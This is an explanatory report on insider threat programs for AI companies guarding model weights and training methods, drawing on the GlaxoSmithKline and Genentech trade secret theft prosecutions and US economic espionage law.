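# Insider threat programs for protecting AI model weights: what trade secret theft in biotech shows

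## Insider threat programs, trade secret law and what AI companies need to protect

An insider threat program is the set of vetting, access rules, monitoring, investigation and exit procedures that an organization uses to guard against harm from its own people. Government agencies and defense contractors have long run such programs. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, now need them to protect the files that hold a finished model and the unpublished methods for building the next one. Drug and biotech companies have been guarding valuable research from their own scientists for decades. They have sometimes failed, and the records of the resulting court cases contain much detail about how those failures happened.

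The practical question is what would stop a trusted researcher with authorized access to the building and network from taking something, and what would reveal the theft if nothing stopped it.

Official definitions of "insider" include people who have done nothing wrong. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies the word to anyone who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, repair staff and the people who develop the products and know what makes them valuable. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used to reserve the word for a person who exploits access or intends to. It dropped that condition in May 2023, partly because the old definition did not clearly separate the whole workforce from the few people who become a threat. An insider threat program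 therefore covers everybody, and the incidents it addresses range from an honest employee mistyping an email address to deliberate theft.

### The parts of a program, in the order an employee meets them

The glossary of NIST, the US federal standards institute, defines an *insider threat program* as a coordinated collection of capabilities to "deter, detect, and mitigate the unauthorized disclosure of information". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), the federal guide for government agencies, covers a named senior official, program staff and employee training first, then access, network monitoring and response.

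Vetting is the first measure an employee encounters. The employer checks that applicants are who they say they are, that they did the work they list, and that they have no hidden tie to a competitor or a foreign government. These checks are meant to keep out people who apply intending to steal, who seem to be fairly rare. In a British study of insider cases that NPSA cites, 6 percent were deliberate infiltration and 76 percent were self-initiated, meaning that someone already inside saw an opportunity. The study was not limited to research theft, where the shares could be different. Still, a background check cannot detect an intention to steal that someone forms after being hired.

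After hiring, access rules limit what an employee can reach. Compartmentalization divides secrets so that each person can reach only the parts their job requires. Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as copying a protected file. Unlike vetting, these rules work whatever an employee's motive and whenever it arises. But they can't withhold a method from a researcher whose job is to improve it.

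Monitoring tracks what people do with their access. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files leaving by email, upload, print or removable drive, and can block them. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) flags activity that is unusual for a person or role, such as a chemist who normally opens ten documents a week suddenly downloading a thousand. Monitoring is mainly meant to detect theft, but it may also deter it, though only if staff know about the monitoring. Detection remains difficult because an insider stealing files looks a lot like one doing their job, opening the same files with the same password.

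An alert is therefore only a lead, and someone has to find out whether the employee made the thousand downloads to steal the files or to meet a deadline. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in January 2026 that CISA's main recommendation was a multi-disciplinary team to oversee the program. A team can combine facts that look innocent separately. The IT department sees the download, human resources knows about the resignation letter, and only the head of the laboratory can tell whether the project needed those files. During the investigation, the company can also limit the damage by cutting off access or going to court before a recipient can use what it received.

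The last stage is the employee's exit, when the company closes accounts, collects devices and reminds the leaver of the confidentiality agreement. A careful company also reviews that person's recent activity. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine lists "adverse employee separations" among the new material. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes an "elevated-risk window" around involuntary or contentious departures. An exit interview can deter a wavering employee and a log review can detect a theft, but neither can recover a file the employee took a year earlier.

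The official guides recommend sensible practices but mostly do not report tests of how well they work. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defense institute RUSI, calls personnel security a relatively underdeveloped field of customs and practices, many of which have "little solid basis in evidence". This lack of evidence is a strong reason to study actual thefts, in which at least some of these controls faced a real adversary.

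### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might work out from the weights. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy or enforce its usage rules on it, because it does both on its own servers.

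Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. They include model designs, ways of choosing training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be stated in a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

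The most important difference for insider risk is that weights are a large file that a company can keep on servers, while algorithmic secrets are spread over code on developers' machines, design documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and most people who use a model at work don't need to read the whole file, so the company can keep it off laptops and watch the few ways the file could leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that algorithmic insights lack a natural "size defense", and they doubt that complete isolation is feasible.

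A recent arrest shows that the second problem extends beyond computers. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room (Associated Press, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer, but the recording attempt remains an allegation. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information. They may be right, but software that inspects outgoing files would miss a conversation that a device in the room stored or transmitted on its own.

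Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but only that model. A stolen training method can improve every model that whoever holds it builds afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who has them.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made two kinds of trade secret theft federal crimes. Under title 18 of the U.S. Code, section 1831 covers economic espionage, which is theft for the benefit of a foreign government, and section 1832 covers theft for economic gain. For both crimes, title 18 defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information of almost any form that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and whose owner "has taken reasonable measures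 to keep such information secret". On its face, this definition fits a file of model weights and a training method equally well.

| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent tied to one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant must intend it or know it will follow | No such requirement |
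| Link to commerce | A product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | None |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest standard fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |

Under either section, the defendant must have knowingly taken, copied, sent or received the secret without authorization. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner lost money. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the defendant's state of mind is what counts, and that attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as a completed theft. In an attempt case, the government does not have to use a real secret, so investigators can set up a sting without handing over the information they are trying to protect.

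In 2012, an appeals court held that the commerce requirement in section 1832, as then worded, covered only secrets related to products that were sold or meant for sale. Congress then widened the requirement to cover a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. Without that change, a defendant who took code that an AI company uses only internally could have argued that the statute did not apply.

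Under section 1831, the recipient must be a foreign government, its agent, or an organization that the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, manages or dominates. A scientist who takes files to a private company abroad cannot be convicted of economic espionage unless prosecutors show that the company has such a tie to a foreign government and that the scientist intended to benefit that government or knew the theft would. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section (2023) sets the maximum fine for an organization at the greater of $10 million or three times the value of the secret, which includes the research costs that the thief avoided. For a drug or a frontier model, those avoided costs could be most of that value.

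Prosecutors also have discretion. The *Economic Espionage* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual requires the head of the National Security Division to approve any charge under section 1831. For both offenses, prosecutors weigh foreign government involvement, the size of the economic injury, the type of secret, the available civil remedies and the deterrent value of a prosecution. According to the policy, the Act was not meant to make every trade secret theft a federal crime. Prosecuted cases are therefore not a random sample of trade secret thefts.

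Information is a trade secret only if the company took "reasonable measures" to protect it, so prosecutors have to show the court what controls the company had. This makes these cases useful for studying security. In an appeal over the design of Goodyear's tire-assembly machines, the judges pointed to a fence, a security checkpoint, advance permission for visitors, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. The Congressional Research Service reports that other courts have accepted locked rooms, guards, document labels and need-to-know access.

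Trade secret law requires only a reasonable effort to protect the secret, and a company can meet that standard with measures that would barely slow a determined employee. The Goodyear court said that a company need not keep "its own employees and suppliers in the dark" about machines they work with. Whenever a theft was completed, the measures that satisfied the court had already failed to prevent it. The record of those measures is still valuable, though it comes largely from a side with every reason to make them look good.

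Labels and training also help prove in court what the defendant knew. Judges disagree about how much knowledge the law requires. Some require that the defendant knew the information had the general attributes of a trade secret, while a federal appeals court held in 2023 that knowing it was proprietary was enough. Under either standard, a signed agreement and a "confidential" stamp make it harder for a defendant to claim ignorance.

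Trade secret law is weakest when employees carry secrets in their memory, which leaves algorithmic secrets exposed. The Justice Department holds that memorizing a secret and then misusing it can be a crime, but the Act does not cover the skill and general knowledge that an employee has lawfully built up. The department also warns that defendants may argue that "great minds think alike". It prefers tangible evidence of copying, but a researcher who joins a rival and rebuilds a training method from memory may leave none.

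### Why biotech

A new drug takes years of costly research, yet the valuable part can be a formula, a protocol for growing cells or a folder of test results. Scientists move between companies, universities and start-ups, and each new employer hires them largely for what they know. Many trained in academic laboratories, where researchers are expected to share results and advance by publishing. AI researchers work under much the same conditions. AI companies, like drug companies, are private firms that have to recruit in an open market and cannot run their offices like intelligence agencies.

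Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution*, a law firm note, mentions the prosecution of employees accused of taking secrets from the drug company Genentech to help a company in Taiwan make similar medicines. The note also observed that prosecutors were increasingly willing to bring cases that involved no foreign actor. An insider threat program that watches only for foreign spies would therefore miss some biotech theft.

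Most of the stolen biotech secrets were documents, whereas a frontier model's weights are multi-terabyte files. This difference hardly matters for algorithmic secrets, since a recipe for training a model can be emailed as easily as a procedure for purifying a protein. But the biotech cases offer little direct evidence on whether a cap on outgoing data would stop someone from copying the weights, because a few hundred documents would fit under any cap that still let people do their jobs.

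## The GlaxoSmithKline case: scientists who supplied their own start-up

Two scientists working at the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sent its research to a start-up in China for years. One of them, Yu Xue, was the start-up's largest shareholder. *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, a 2022 appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, puts her share of the theft at about 200 documents.

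Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2016 indictment, *United States of America v. Yu Xue*. Yu Xue later pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and prosecutors dropped the other charges, so much of the indictment remains allegation. But it quotes at length from her emails and messages, which are hard to explain innocently.

GSK had rules against nearly everything Yu Xue did. Staff at its research site in Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, signed a code of conduct every year that forbade them to send confidential files to personal email accounts or to keep company data on home computers and USB drives. A banner at each login warned that GSK could monitor the system, and databases of confidential files displayed their own warning. GSK also trained its staff in handling secrets and ran a Controlled Document Management System, which prosecutors described as a program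 to prevent theft but did not explain further. Of these measures, only the document system and any monitoring GSK actually did could have hindered her.

### From the first email to the last

The earliest dated act in the indictment took place on February 13, 2012, when Yu Xue, who had worked at GSK since 2006, emailed a company presentation on antibody design to her colleague Lucy Xi. Xi forwarded it to her husband, Yan Mei, a medicinal chemist outside GSK. Prosecutors classed the presentation as confidential but not a trade secret. By April the group was circulating business plans for a new company, and by June it included Tao Li, a molecular biologist with a doctorate from the same university as Yu Xue. That month Yu Xue told Li to remove the word "Philadelphia" from a marketing document because many GSK people would be at the conference where they planned to use it.

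On July 2 she sent Li the first document that prosecutors charged as a stolen trade secret, a presentation on a GSK monoclonal antibody against HER3. Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target, and HER3 is a receptor that some cancer cells carry in excess. The presentation identified a candidate for clinical trials and included early data and a draft development plan. Two weeks later she registered Renopharma, Inc. in Delaware. Its sister companies operated in Nanjing and Shanghai. She wrote in an email that she had a 30 percent stake, which Li held for her, and that Li and Mei had 21 percent each. Li planned to sell antibody design services for one to three years and then spend another three or four developing Renopharma's own drugs.

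In August 2012, Yu Xue's twin sister, Tian Xue, asked whether she would quit GSK. Yu Xue said no and added, "This is why I am the core figure." She was apparently more useful to Renopharma inside GSK than in an office in Nanjing. An insider threat program that concentrates on people who resign would have had no resignation to react to.

She usually emailed files from her GSK account to her personal one, then on to Li, Mei or her sister. She also downloaded a large amount of material to a thumb drive or similar device. The partners knew that email was risky, and in January 2013 Li asked her to give him one set of information in person. Yet the indictment lists emails from her GSK account to her personal account in April and November 2013, twice in February 2014 and again in February 2015. One of the February 2014 attachments was a quality control report containing an exact DNA sequence and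 marked "confidential" at the foot of every page. A basic function of data loss prevention software is to catch files like that when someone sends them to a private address.

Some of the documents covered about a dozen products in development, including some that Yu Xue was not working on. Others described how GSK makes its drugs. On March 3, 2014 alone, nine documents went out on growing cells, purifying the antibodies they produce and clearing viruses from the product. Some were training material for staff rotating through GSK's laboratories. Such material would suit a start-up very well, since it was written for people who do not yet know how to do the work.

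GSK had also invested heavily in what it called platforms, standard procedures for developing whole classes of product. Prosecutors argued that these could cut Renopharma's costs even if it never copied a GSK drug. The platforms are the closest thing in the case to a method for training AI models. Tighter compartmentalization might have kept Yu Xue away from other teams' products, but she would still have had the procedures she used every day and the slides she had written herself.

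Lucy Xi's part in the charged thefts was much smaller. She emailed Mei a summary of GSK's antibody research and told him to study it for his future business. The indictment dates the email January 1, 2013, but the U.S. Department of Justice's plea announcement, *Fourth Defendant Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from GlaxoSmithKline*, dates it January 2015.

The partners were seriously frightened once, in October 2013, when they read that prosecutors had charged scientists at another drug company, Eli Lilly, with stealing trade secrets. GSK called its staff to a meeting and set up a hotline. "So scary," Yu Xue wrote to Li, and she asked him not to send out anything containing GSK data. But eleven of the sixteen emails that prosecutors charged as wire fraud were sent after that meeting, the first of them four weeks later. Prosecutors eventually withdrew the Lilly charges, as The Philadelphia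 Inquirer's *Feds* (2016) reported.

The last email in the indictment is dated August 17, 2015. It had a 17-page Renopharma document attached, containing the note "Be careful, GSK data."

### What set off the investigation

Neither the indictment nor the appeals court's opinion explains what first alerted GSK or the FBI. The evidence was mostly email. WHYY's *Scientists charged with attempt to steal trade secrets from GlaxoSmithKline* reported that investigators had gone through several years of messages among the five suspects. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a prosecutor wrote in early 2016 that the FBI had caught the group "through a series of email search warrants". Agents need grounds before a judge will approve a warrant, so something must have raised suspicion earlier. It could have been an alert from GSK's computers, a call to the hotline or a tip from outside. Fortune's *Five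 Charged in U.S. with Stealing Secrets from GlaxoSmithKline* (2016) noted that GSK knew about the investigation by the time of the criminal complaint.

Prosecutors did not say that any company control raised an alarm. This does not prove that every control failed, because prosecutors could prove theft without describing GSK's monitoring, and GSK had good reason to keep it private. But if an alarm did go off early, it did not lead GSK to fire Yu Xue before her arrest. The FBI arrested her on January 5, 2016. GSK fired her the next day, according to Berkrot (2016), in *Five Charged in U.S. with Stealing Secrets from GlaxoSmithKline*.

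Prosecutors filed the complaint on December 29, 2015, three years and ten months after the first dated email. The theft may have begun earlier, since a revised indictment of May 2017 put the start of the conspiracy in 2010. GSK may also have become suspicious well before the complaint, so it is uncertain how long the theft went undetected.

### Arrests, pleas and a fugitive

The grand jury's first indictment had 43 counts, covering conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and theft of trade secrets, but not economic espionage. Outsiders had some reason to be wary of the case. Fierce Pharma's *Another legal test for U.S. in case of Chinese scientists* pointed out that the same FBI agent had investigated Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist against whom prosecutors had recently dropped charges. But the evidence in this case held up. Agents found GSK documents on Li's computer when they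 arrested him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GlaxoSmithKline Scientist Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets*. Four of the five original defendants eventually pleaded guilty. The fifth, Mei, was living in China as a fugitive when the Justice Department last described his status, in May 2022. Prosecutors separately charged a sixth person, Yu Xue's brother Gongda, in 2018.

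| Defendant | Part in the case | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Xue | GSK scientist and Renopharma founder | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets, August 2018 | 8 months |
| Tao Li | Renopharma founder | Pleaded guilty to the same charge, September 2018 | 59 days, already served |
| Lucy Xi | GSK scientist, married to Mei | Pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, January 2022 | Not stated in the plea announcement |
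| Tian Xue | Agreed to hold her twin sister's proceeds | Pleaded guilty to money laundering conspiracy | Not stated in the department's announcements |
| Gongda Xue | Exchanged research with his sister | Convicted by a jury, May 2022 | Hearing scheduled for August 15, 2022 |
| Yan Mei | Renopharma founder | Fugitive in China | None |

### The brother in Switzerland

Gongda Xue worked from 2008 to 2014 at the Friedrich Miescher Institute in Basel, a biomedical institute affiliated with the drug company Novartis. He did basic research for publication in journals, though he too had signed a confidentiality agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets*, he sent his sister, Yu Xue, the institute's research into anti-cancer products, and she sent him GSK's. US authorities also accused him of running tests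 at the institute, according to Swissinfo's *Chinese researcher in ‘economic warfare’ case loses appeal* (2019).

He had no formal role in Renopharma. About four months before his sister's arrest, he started his own company in Switzerland, Abba Therapeutics, which also aimed to develop cancer drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Extradited from Switzerland, Chinese scientist to stand trial in Philly* (2020) reported that his lawyers described her as the driving force and that prosecutors did not charge him over the institute's documents.

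Swiss authorities arrested him in May 2019. He fought extradition but lost, and arrived in the United States that December. In May 2022 a Philadelphia jury convicted him of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and wire fraud, according to BioSpace's *Extradited Scientist Found Guilty of Stealing GSK Secrets*.

The institute would have struggled to spot any of this. Its scientists routinely write to colleagues elsewhere about unpublished results, so an email to a sister in the same field would hardly stand out. Many AI researchers also have friends and relatives at other laboratories, and a company can't sensibly treat every such tie as a warning sign.

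### A loss of $1 billion, or of nothing

Yu Xue and Li admitted the conspiracy but disputed the value of what they had taken. Their plea agreements left that question to the judge, Joel Slomsky. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms for a larger "loss", with the largest increase above $550 million. The government's economist put the loss at more than $1 billion, for which the guidelines would have recommended life imprisonment, although the plea agreements capped the sentences at ten years for Yu Xue and seven for Li. The defense put the loss at $0, which gave a range of 12 to 18 months for Yu Xue and 10 to 16 months for Li.

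At a three-day hearing, the defense's scientific expert testified that much of the information was in textbooks or in GSK's own patent applications. The expert had also seen no evidence that Renopharma had used it to develop a competing product. Yu Xue's lawyers had earlier compared the documents to "a single puzzle piece in a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle". The defense could also quote GSK, which had obvious reasons to reassure investors after the theft and had told reporters in January 2016 that it did not believe the breach had any material impact on its business or research.

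In *United States v. Xue* (2020), Judge Slomsky of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania set the loss at $0. Nobody disputed that GSK had lost no money, so the ruling depended on intended loss, which the guidelines define as the financial harm a defendant "purposely sought to inflict". Prosecutors had offered evidence of what the information cost to develop and what it might sell for, but had not shown that Yu Xue and Li wanted GSK to lose that amount. Slomsky also found that the two had not used the secrets to attract investors or develop competing products, and he treated Renopharma's financial statements as puffery. He conceded that the outcome "may seem discomforting".

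The appeals court upheld the ruling in August 2022. It followed an earlier appeal by a man who stole files on trading algorithms from two high-frequency trading firms, in which the judges also refused to assume that a thief intends a loss equal to the cost of development. Prosecutors would face the same problem with stolen AI training code. They could still point to what the thief hoped to gain, which the appeals judges accepted can sometimes be evidence of intended harm.

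Slomsky was mainly deciding what harm the defendants had intended to GSK, so his ruling doesn't mean that the documents were worthless, although he added that the defendants had sufficiently rebutted the government's valuation. Renopharma had sold nothing developed from GSK's information when the FBI stepped in, and a thief caught that early will often look like one who intended little harm. Companies should still want early detection, but they shouldn't count on a long sentence to deter the next employee. Fierce Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline gets no payday from high-profile trade-secrets theft case* reported that Slomsky also refused to order repayment of nearly $400,000 in GSK's legal expenses. Other defendants have fared worse over far smaller sums. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* cites a former General Electric engineer who received 24 months in a case with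 restitution of $1.4 million.

When the Justice Department announced Gongda Xue's conviction, about nineteen months after Slomsky's ruling, it still said that Renopharma had tried to rebrand GSK's products and sell them for billions of dollars. It also cited Renopharma's own projection that the company could be worth $10 billion. The jury's guilty verdict did not settle what the information was worth.

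### Chinese government money, but no known recruiter

The department's announcements also describe Renopharma as financed by the Chinese government. The public support was modest. The grants, awards and subsidies itemized in the indictment total about 1.8 million yuan between February 2014 and May 2015, and Li put the figure at almost two million, or roughly $300,000. More than half came from a single grant to promote science and technology. Smaller amounts came from a provincial innovation fund, a science park in Nanjing and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, and one payment was labeled "Talents Funding". Renopharma also received a tax break and free laboratory space. The Philadelphia Inquirer later put the grants at more than $2 million, apparently confusing yuan with dollars. According to Li, most of the company's money came from two private investors.

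Prosecutors did not show that any Chinese official recruited the scientists, and the messages suggest that the scientists made the first approach. In August 2012, when Renopharma, Inc. already existed, Yu Xue told her sister she would go to China to persuade officials to invest. She planned a two-hour presentation, expensive gifts for two of the officials and a request for 15 million yuan. The first government grant in the indictment came eighteen months later. At a hearing in 2016, prosecutors argued that "apparently corrupt" officials had supported Renopharma for years, while Li's lawyer compared the money to the development grants American states give businesses. Both could be partly right, since an official can take a gift and still award an ordinary grant.

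*Chinese American scientist admits plot to steal GlaxoSmithKline's secrets* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) quotes Yu Xue telling the judge that "at the very beginning" she had no intention of stealing anything. The timing makes it plausible that she formed the plan after GSK hired her, although defendants have every reason to say so at a plea hearing. The earliest date prosecutors gave for the conspiracy, January 2010, was more than three years after she joined. If she did form the plan later, a background check in 2006 would have found no sign of it. The prospect of public money in China may well have made the plan more attractive, even if no official ever suggested it.

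## The Genentech case: a senior scientist who worked secretly for a competitor

Xanthe Lam was a scientist at Genentech, a Californian biotech company that Roche owns. In 2013, after 27 years there, she secretly took a second job at JHL Biotech, a start-up in Taiwan that was developing its own versions of four Genentech drugs. She was still sending Genentech documents to a JHL employee in August 2017.

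The main facts are better established than in the GSK case. Lam and her husband Allen pleaded guilty in July 2021. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Genentech Principal Scientist And Her Husband Convicted Of Crimes*, they admitted passing confidential information to scientists at Genentech's competitors from 2009 onwards. JHL's two founders pleaded guilty a month later. Much of the day-to-day detail comes from Genentech's (2018) request for an injunction, filed a week after it sued JHL and six individuals. The request is a plaintiff's brief, but it quotes emails, download logs and interviews in which Lam admitted most of what she had done. Judge William Alsup noted in the *Omnibus Order on Motions to Dismiss, Motion for Provisional Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019) that JHL did not try to dispute the specific activities.

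The four drugs are biologics, proteins made by living cells. Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin treat cancers, and Pulmozyme treats cystic fibrosis. A competitor can't copy a biologic exactly, so it has to convince regulators that its version, called a biosimilar, is highly similar to the original. Genentech discloses what is in its drugs but keeps secret the details of many of its tests, the limits a batch must meet and the formulations it rejected. Lam supplied this secret information. AI companies are in much the same position when they release a model but not the training method or the list of failed experiments.

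### Documents from someone entitled to read them

Genentech kept its files in DocLink, a password-protected repository. Employees had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and certify every year that they were following company rules. But a password check could confirm only that the person logging in was Xanthe Lam, a senior scientist with broad access. From May 2013 she downloaded confidential documents and saved them on her Genentech laptop in a folder named "JHL". She kept these files alongside JHL's own papers in subfolders such as "Rituxan_JHL" and "Pulmozyme_JHL".

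She often took only a few documents at a time. On February 12, 2014, Allen, by then a JHL consultant, wrote that he was now responsible for policies on raw materials and that documents on the subject would help. The next day she downloaded eleven and sent them to him from her personal email account. Eleven documents would not have triggered an alert for sudden mass downloads. An alert for documents unrelated to her projects might have flagged them, since Genentech said she had no work-related reason to collect the files in her JHL folders. But someone with her seniority could probably have explained an interest in almost any of them.

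Lam told Genentech's lawyers that she had saved documents to external storage devices and emailed them from home. A filter on outgoing company email, the obvious control in the GSK case, would have missed those emails. Genentech's best chance to stop the documents from leaving was when she copied them to the devices.

Some of her most useful help did not require sending a file. When Allen asked about a test limit for JHL's version of Rituxan in September 2013, she told him to call her on Skype because it was "difficult to explain by writing". In April 2015 she edited a JHL protocol for testing its version of Pulmozyme, changing the acidity, potency and temperature figures to match Genentech's. She also got JHL to hire John Chan, a family friend's son who had just finished his doctorate, and talked to him on Skype nearly every week from May 2014 to November 2016. An AI researcher could pass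 on the settings for a training run in the same way.

Alsup paid particular attention to "negative know-how", the knowledge of what doesn't work. A company that has it can skip approaches that failed, and its finished product need not resemble the original. He called the use of such information "virtually untraceable", a phrase from his earlier ruling in a dispute over self-driving cars.

### A husband's name and email address

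Allen Lam had also worked for Genentech. He resigned in 1998, when it emerged that he had started working for another drug company while still employed at Genentech. JHL later hired him as a consultant, with 20,000 stock options and an estimated $10,000 a month. His position then helped conceal his wife's work for JHL.

In January 2014 Rose Lin, JHL's co-founder and chief operating officer, arranged for Xanthe Lam to secretly lead its formulation work, which turns a protein into a stable medicine. San Jose Inside's *Former JHL Biotech Execs Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Exceeding $101 Million* describes the arrangement, which Lin later admitted. JHL had no contract with Xanthe and paid her through Allen. Lin told staff to email their questions to Allen's JHL address and call Xanthe "Allen" in the messages.

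This defeated Genentech's ban on outside work, which relied on employees to tell the truth. Lam repeatedly certified that she was following the code of conduct, and a search for payments or a contract in her name would have found nothing. Asking employees whether anyone in their household works for a competitor might have helped, because an employee in that position would have to either disclose it or tell a lie that the company could check.

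Lam's second job, at JHL, was hard to hide completely. In December 2013 she spent four weeks at the company in Taiwan. She told colleagues at Genentech that she was on vacation, but wrote to a friend at the University of Sydney that she would be at JHL on her "sabbatical". A photographer took her picture with the founders at JHL's grand opening, and she expected to be in charge when they flew home for the holidays. On about December 26 she connected her Genentech laptop to JHL's Wi-Fi network. Forensic examiners discovered the connection years later. A company that routinely checked which networks its laptops had joined could have noticed a competitor's name.

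The Lams had already consulted for another Taiwanese company, Eusol, in 2009, when Lin was its plant manager. Genentech alleged that Xanthe had set up special folders of Genentech documents on her laptop for that job too.

### A borrowed login

In April 2017 Genentech fired James Quach, who had worked there for 17 years, for poor performance. Lam helped him get a job at JHL's new factory in Wuhan, China, where he would help start operations. In July, before he left for Wuhan, he visited her home three times and used her login to copy hundreds of documents from DocLink to a USB drive. The documents described how Genentech ran its manufacturing and met regulators' standards. From Wuhan he asked for more, and Lam emailed them to him. Both admitted this.

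Closing a former employee's account doesn't keep them out if a current employee lends them another one. The repository would have attributed Quach's downloads to Lam. Two-party authorization for bulk downloads would have required Quach and Lam to get a third person's approval. Without it, the best clue was probably the subject matter of the documents, because a drug scientist had little obvious need for hundreds of procedures for running a factory.

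### A tip about another competitor

Genentech had been investigating Lam for nine months when Quach came to her house. On October 11, 2016, an employee had anonymously reported a concern that she was doing improper consulting work. The tip was about AP Biosciences, another Taiwanese competitor, and Genentech later told the court that it had no reason to suspect JHL until mid-November. Lam was exposed by an outside job, which a colleague could hear about, and Genentech found the documents only when it searched for them.

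By then, about seven years had passed since the first transfers the Lams admitted to, and almost three and a half since the first downloads for JHL. Genentech credited the discovery to the tip, not to any alarm from its systems.

Those systems were very useful afterwards. BioSpace's *JHL's Judas Kiss* reported that investigators found the "JHL" folders in Genentech's routine disaster-recovery backups. DocLink's logs showed what Lam had downloaded and when, as far back as July 2013. For example, they showed her downloading a Pulmozyme test procedure on January 9, 2014. She saved it to her "Pulmozyme_JHL" folder and emailed it to Allen the same day. Call and message logs from her laptop and Genentech phone showed how often she spoke to Chan and when she had contacted Lin. Genentech evidently had the data to detect at least some of this years earlier, although it would have been much harder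 to pick out those downloads without a name to start from.

### Eleven months under observation

Genentech left Lam in her job for eleven months after the tip, with her access intact. According to BioCentury's *Trading blows over trade secrets* (2019), the company watched while she channeled data to JHL because the FBI, which was building a criminal case, had asked it to. Quach's three visits happened during this period. It is unclear whether Genentech saw those downloads as they happened, but it did not prevent them.

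JHL argued that this showed a lack of reasonable measures to protect the secrets, and pointed to commercial software that could have blocked emails with certain attachments or to certain addresses. Alsup disagreed, because restricting Lam might have alerted her to the FBI's investigation. He added that further evidence might weaken Genentech's story. BioSpace reported that Genentech brought in the Department of Justice in March 2017. If that is right, the FBI's request cannot explain the first five months, though Genentech may have needed some of that time to investigate.

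The FBI searched the Lams' home early on September 11, 2017. Xanthe then went to work and answered questions from Genentech's lawyers, and the company fired her the following month.

A drug company can perhaps risk leaving a suspect in place to gather evidence. Genentech lost hundreds more documents, but JHL already had hundreds, and the extra evidence may have been worth the loss. An AI company could lose a complete model in one more copying session, so it would have a much stronger reason to cut off access to the weights first and accept a weaker prosecution.

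### The civil suit and the criminal case

The FBI's investigation also delayed Genentech's lawsuit. At the government's request, the company did not sue until October 29, 2018, the day the court unsealed the indictment of the Lams, Chan and Quach. That was two years and eighteen days after the tip, and some of Genentech's state-law claims had a two-year time limit. Alsup left the main trade secret claims in place but permanently dismissed the claim that Lam had breached her duty of loyalty. He also dismissed two related claims but allowed Genentech to rewrite them, since it argued that the two years should be counted from November 2016.

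The wait also had benefits. The government shared evidence that supported the request for an injunction, and Alsup found the resulting record strong. Genentech's lawyers told BioSpace that evidence would probably have been destroyed if the company had sued earlier. They had some reason to think so, because in September 2018, after the criminal investigation had begun, JHL's chief executive, Racho Jordanov, told an employee to delete an email with Genentech documents attached and to have others do the same.

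In March 2019 Alsup ordered the defendants not to use or disclose 66 Genentech documents. JHL also had to return every Genentech document it held and state under oath who had seen the 66. The order would take effect only if Genentech posted a $50 million bond to protect the defendants in case the injunction proved unjustified. The order was narrower than Genentech wanted, partly because the company had waited more than a year after the FBI's search to sue. It let JHL continue seeking regulatory approval for its drugs.

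With the civil and criminal cases running together, the defendants had reason to worry that Genentech would demand documents from Taiwan and give them to prosecutors, who could not easily get them on their own. Alsup therefore barred Genentech from volunteering evidence from the lawsuit to the government, and he let the company's lawyers take home only notes on what they read abroad. He also excused the individual defendants from answering the complaint for the time being, because their answers could incriminate them.

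### How JHL used the documents

Jordanov and Lin had both worked at Genentech for years before they founded JHL in December 2012. They relied on others besides Lam. Jordanov admitted that he had hired several other former Genentech employees and tolerated their bringing documents with them.

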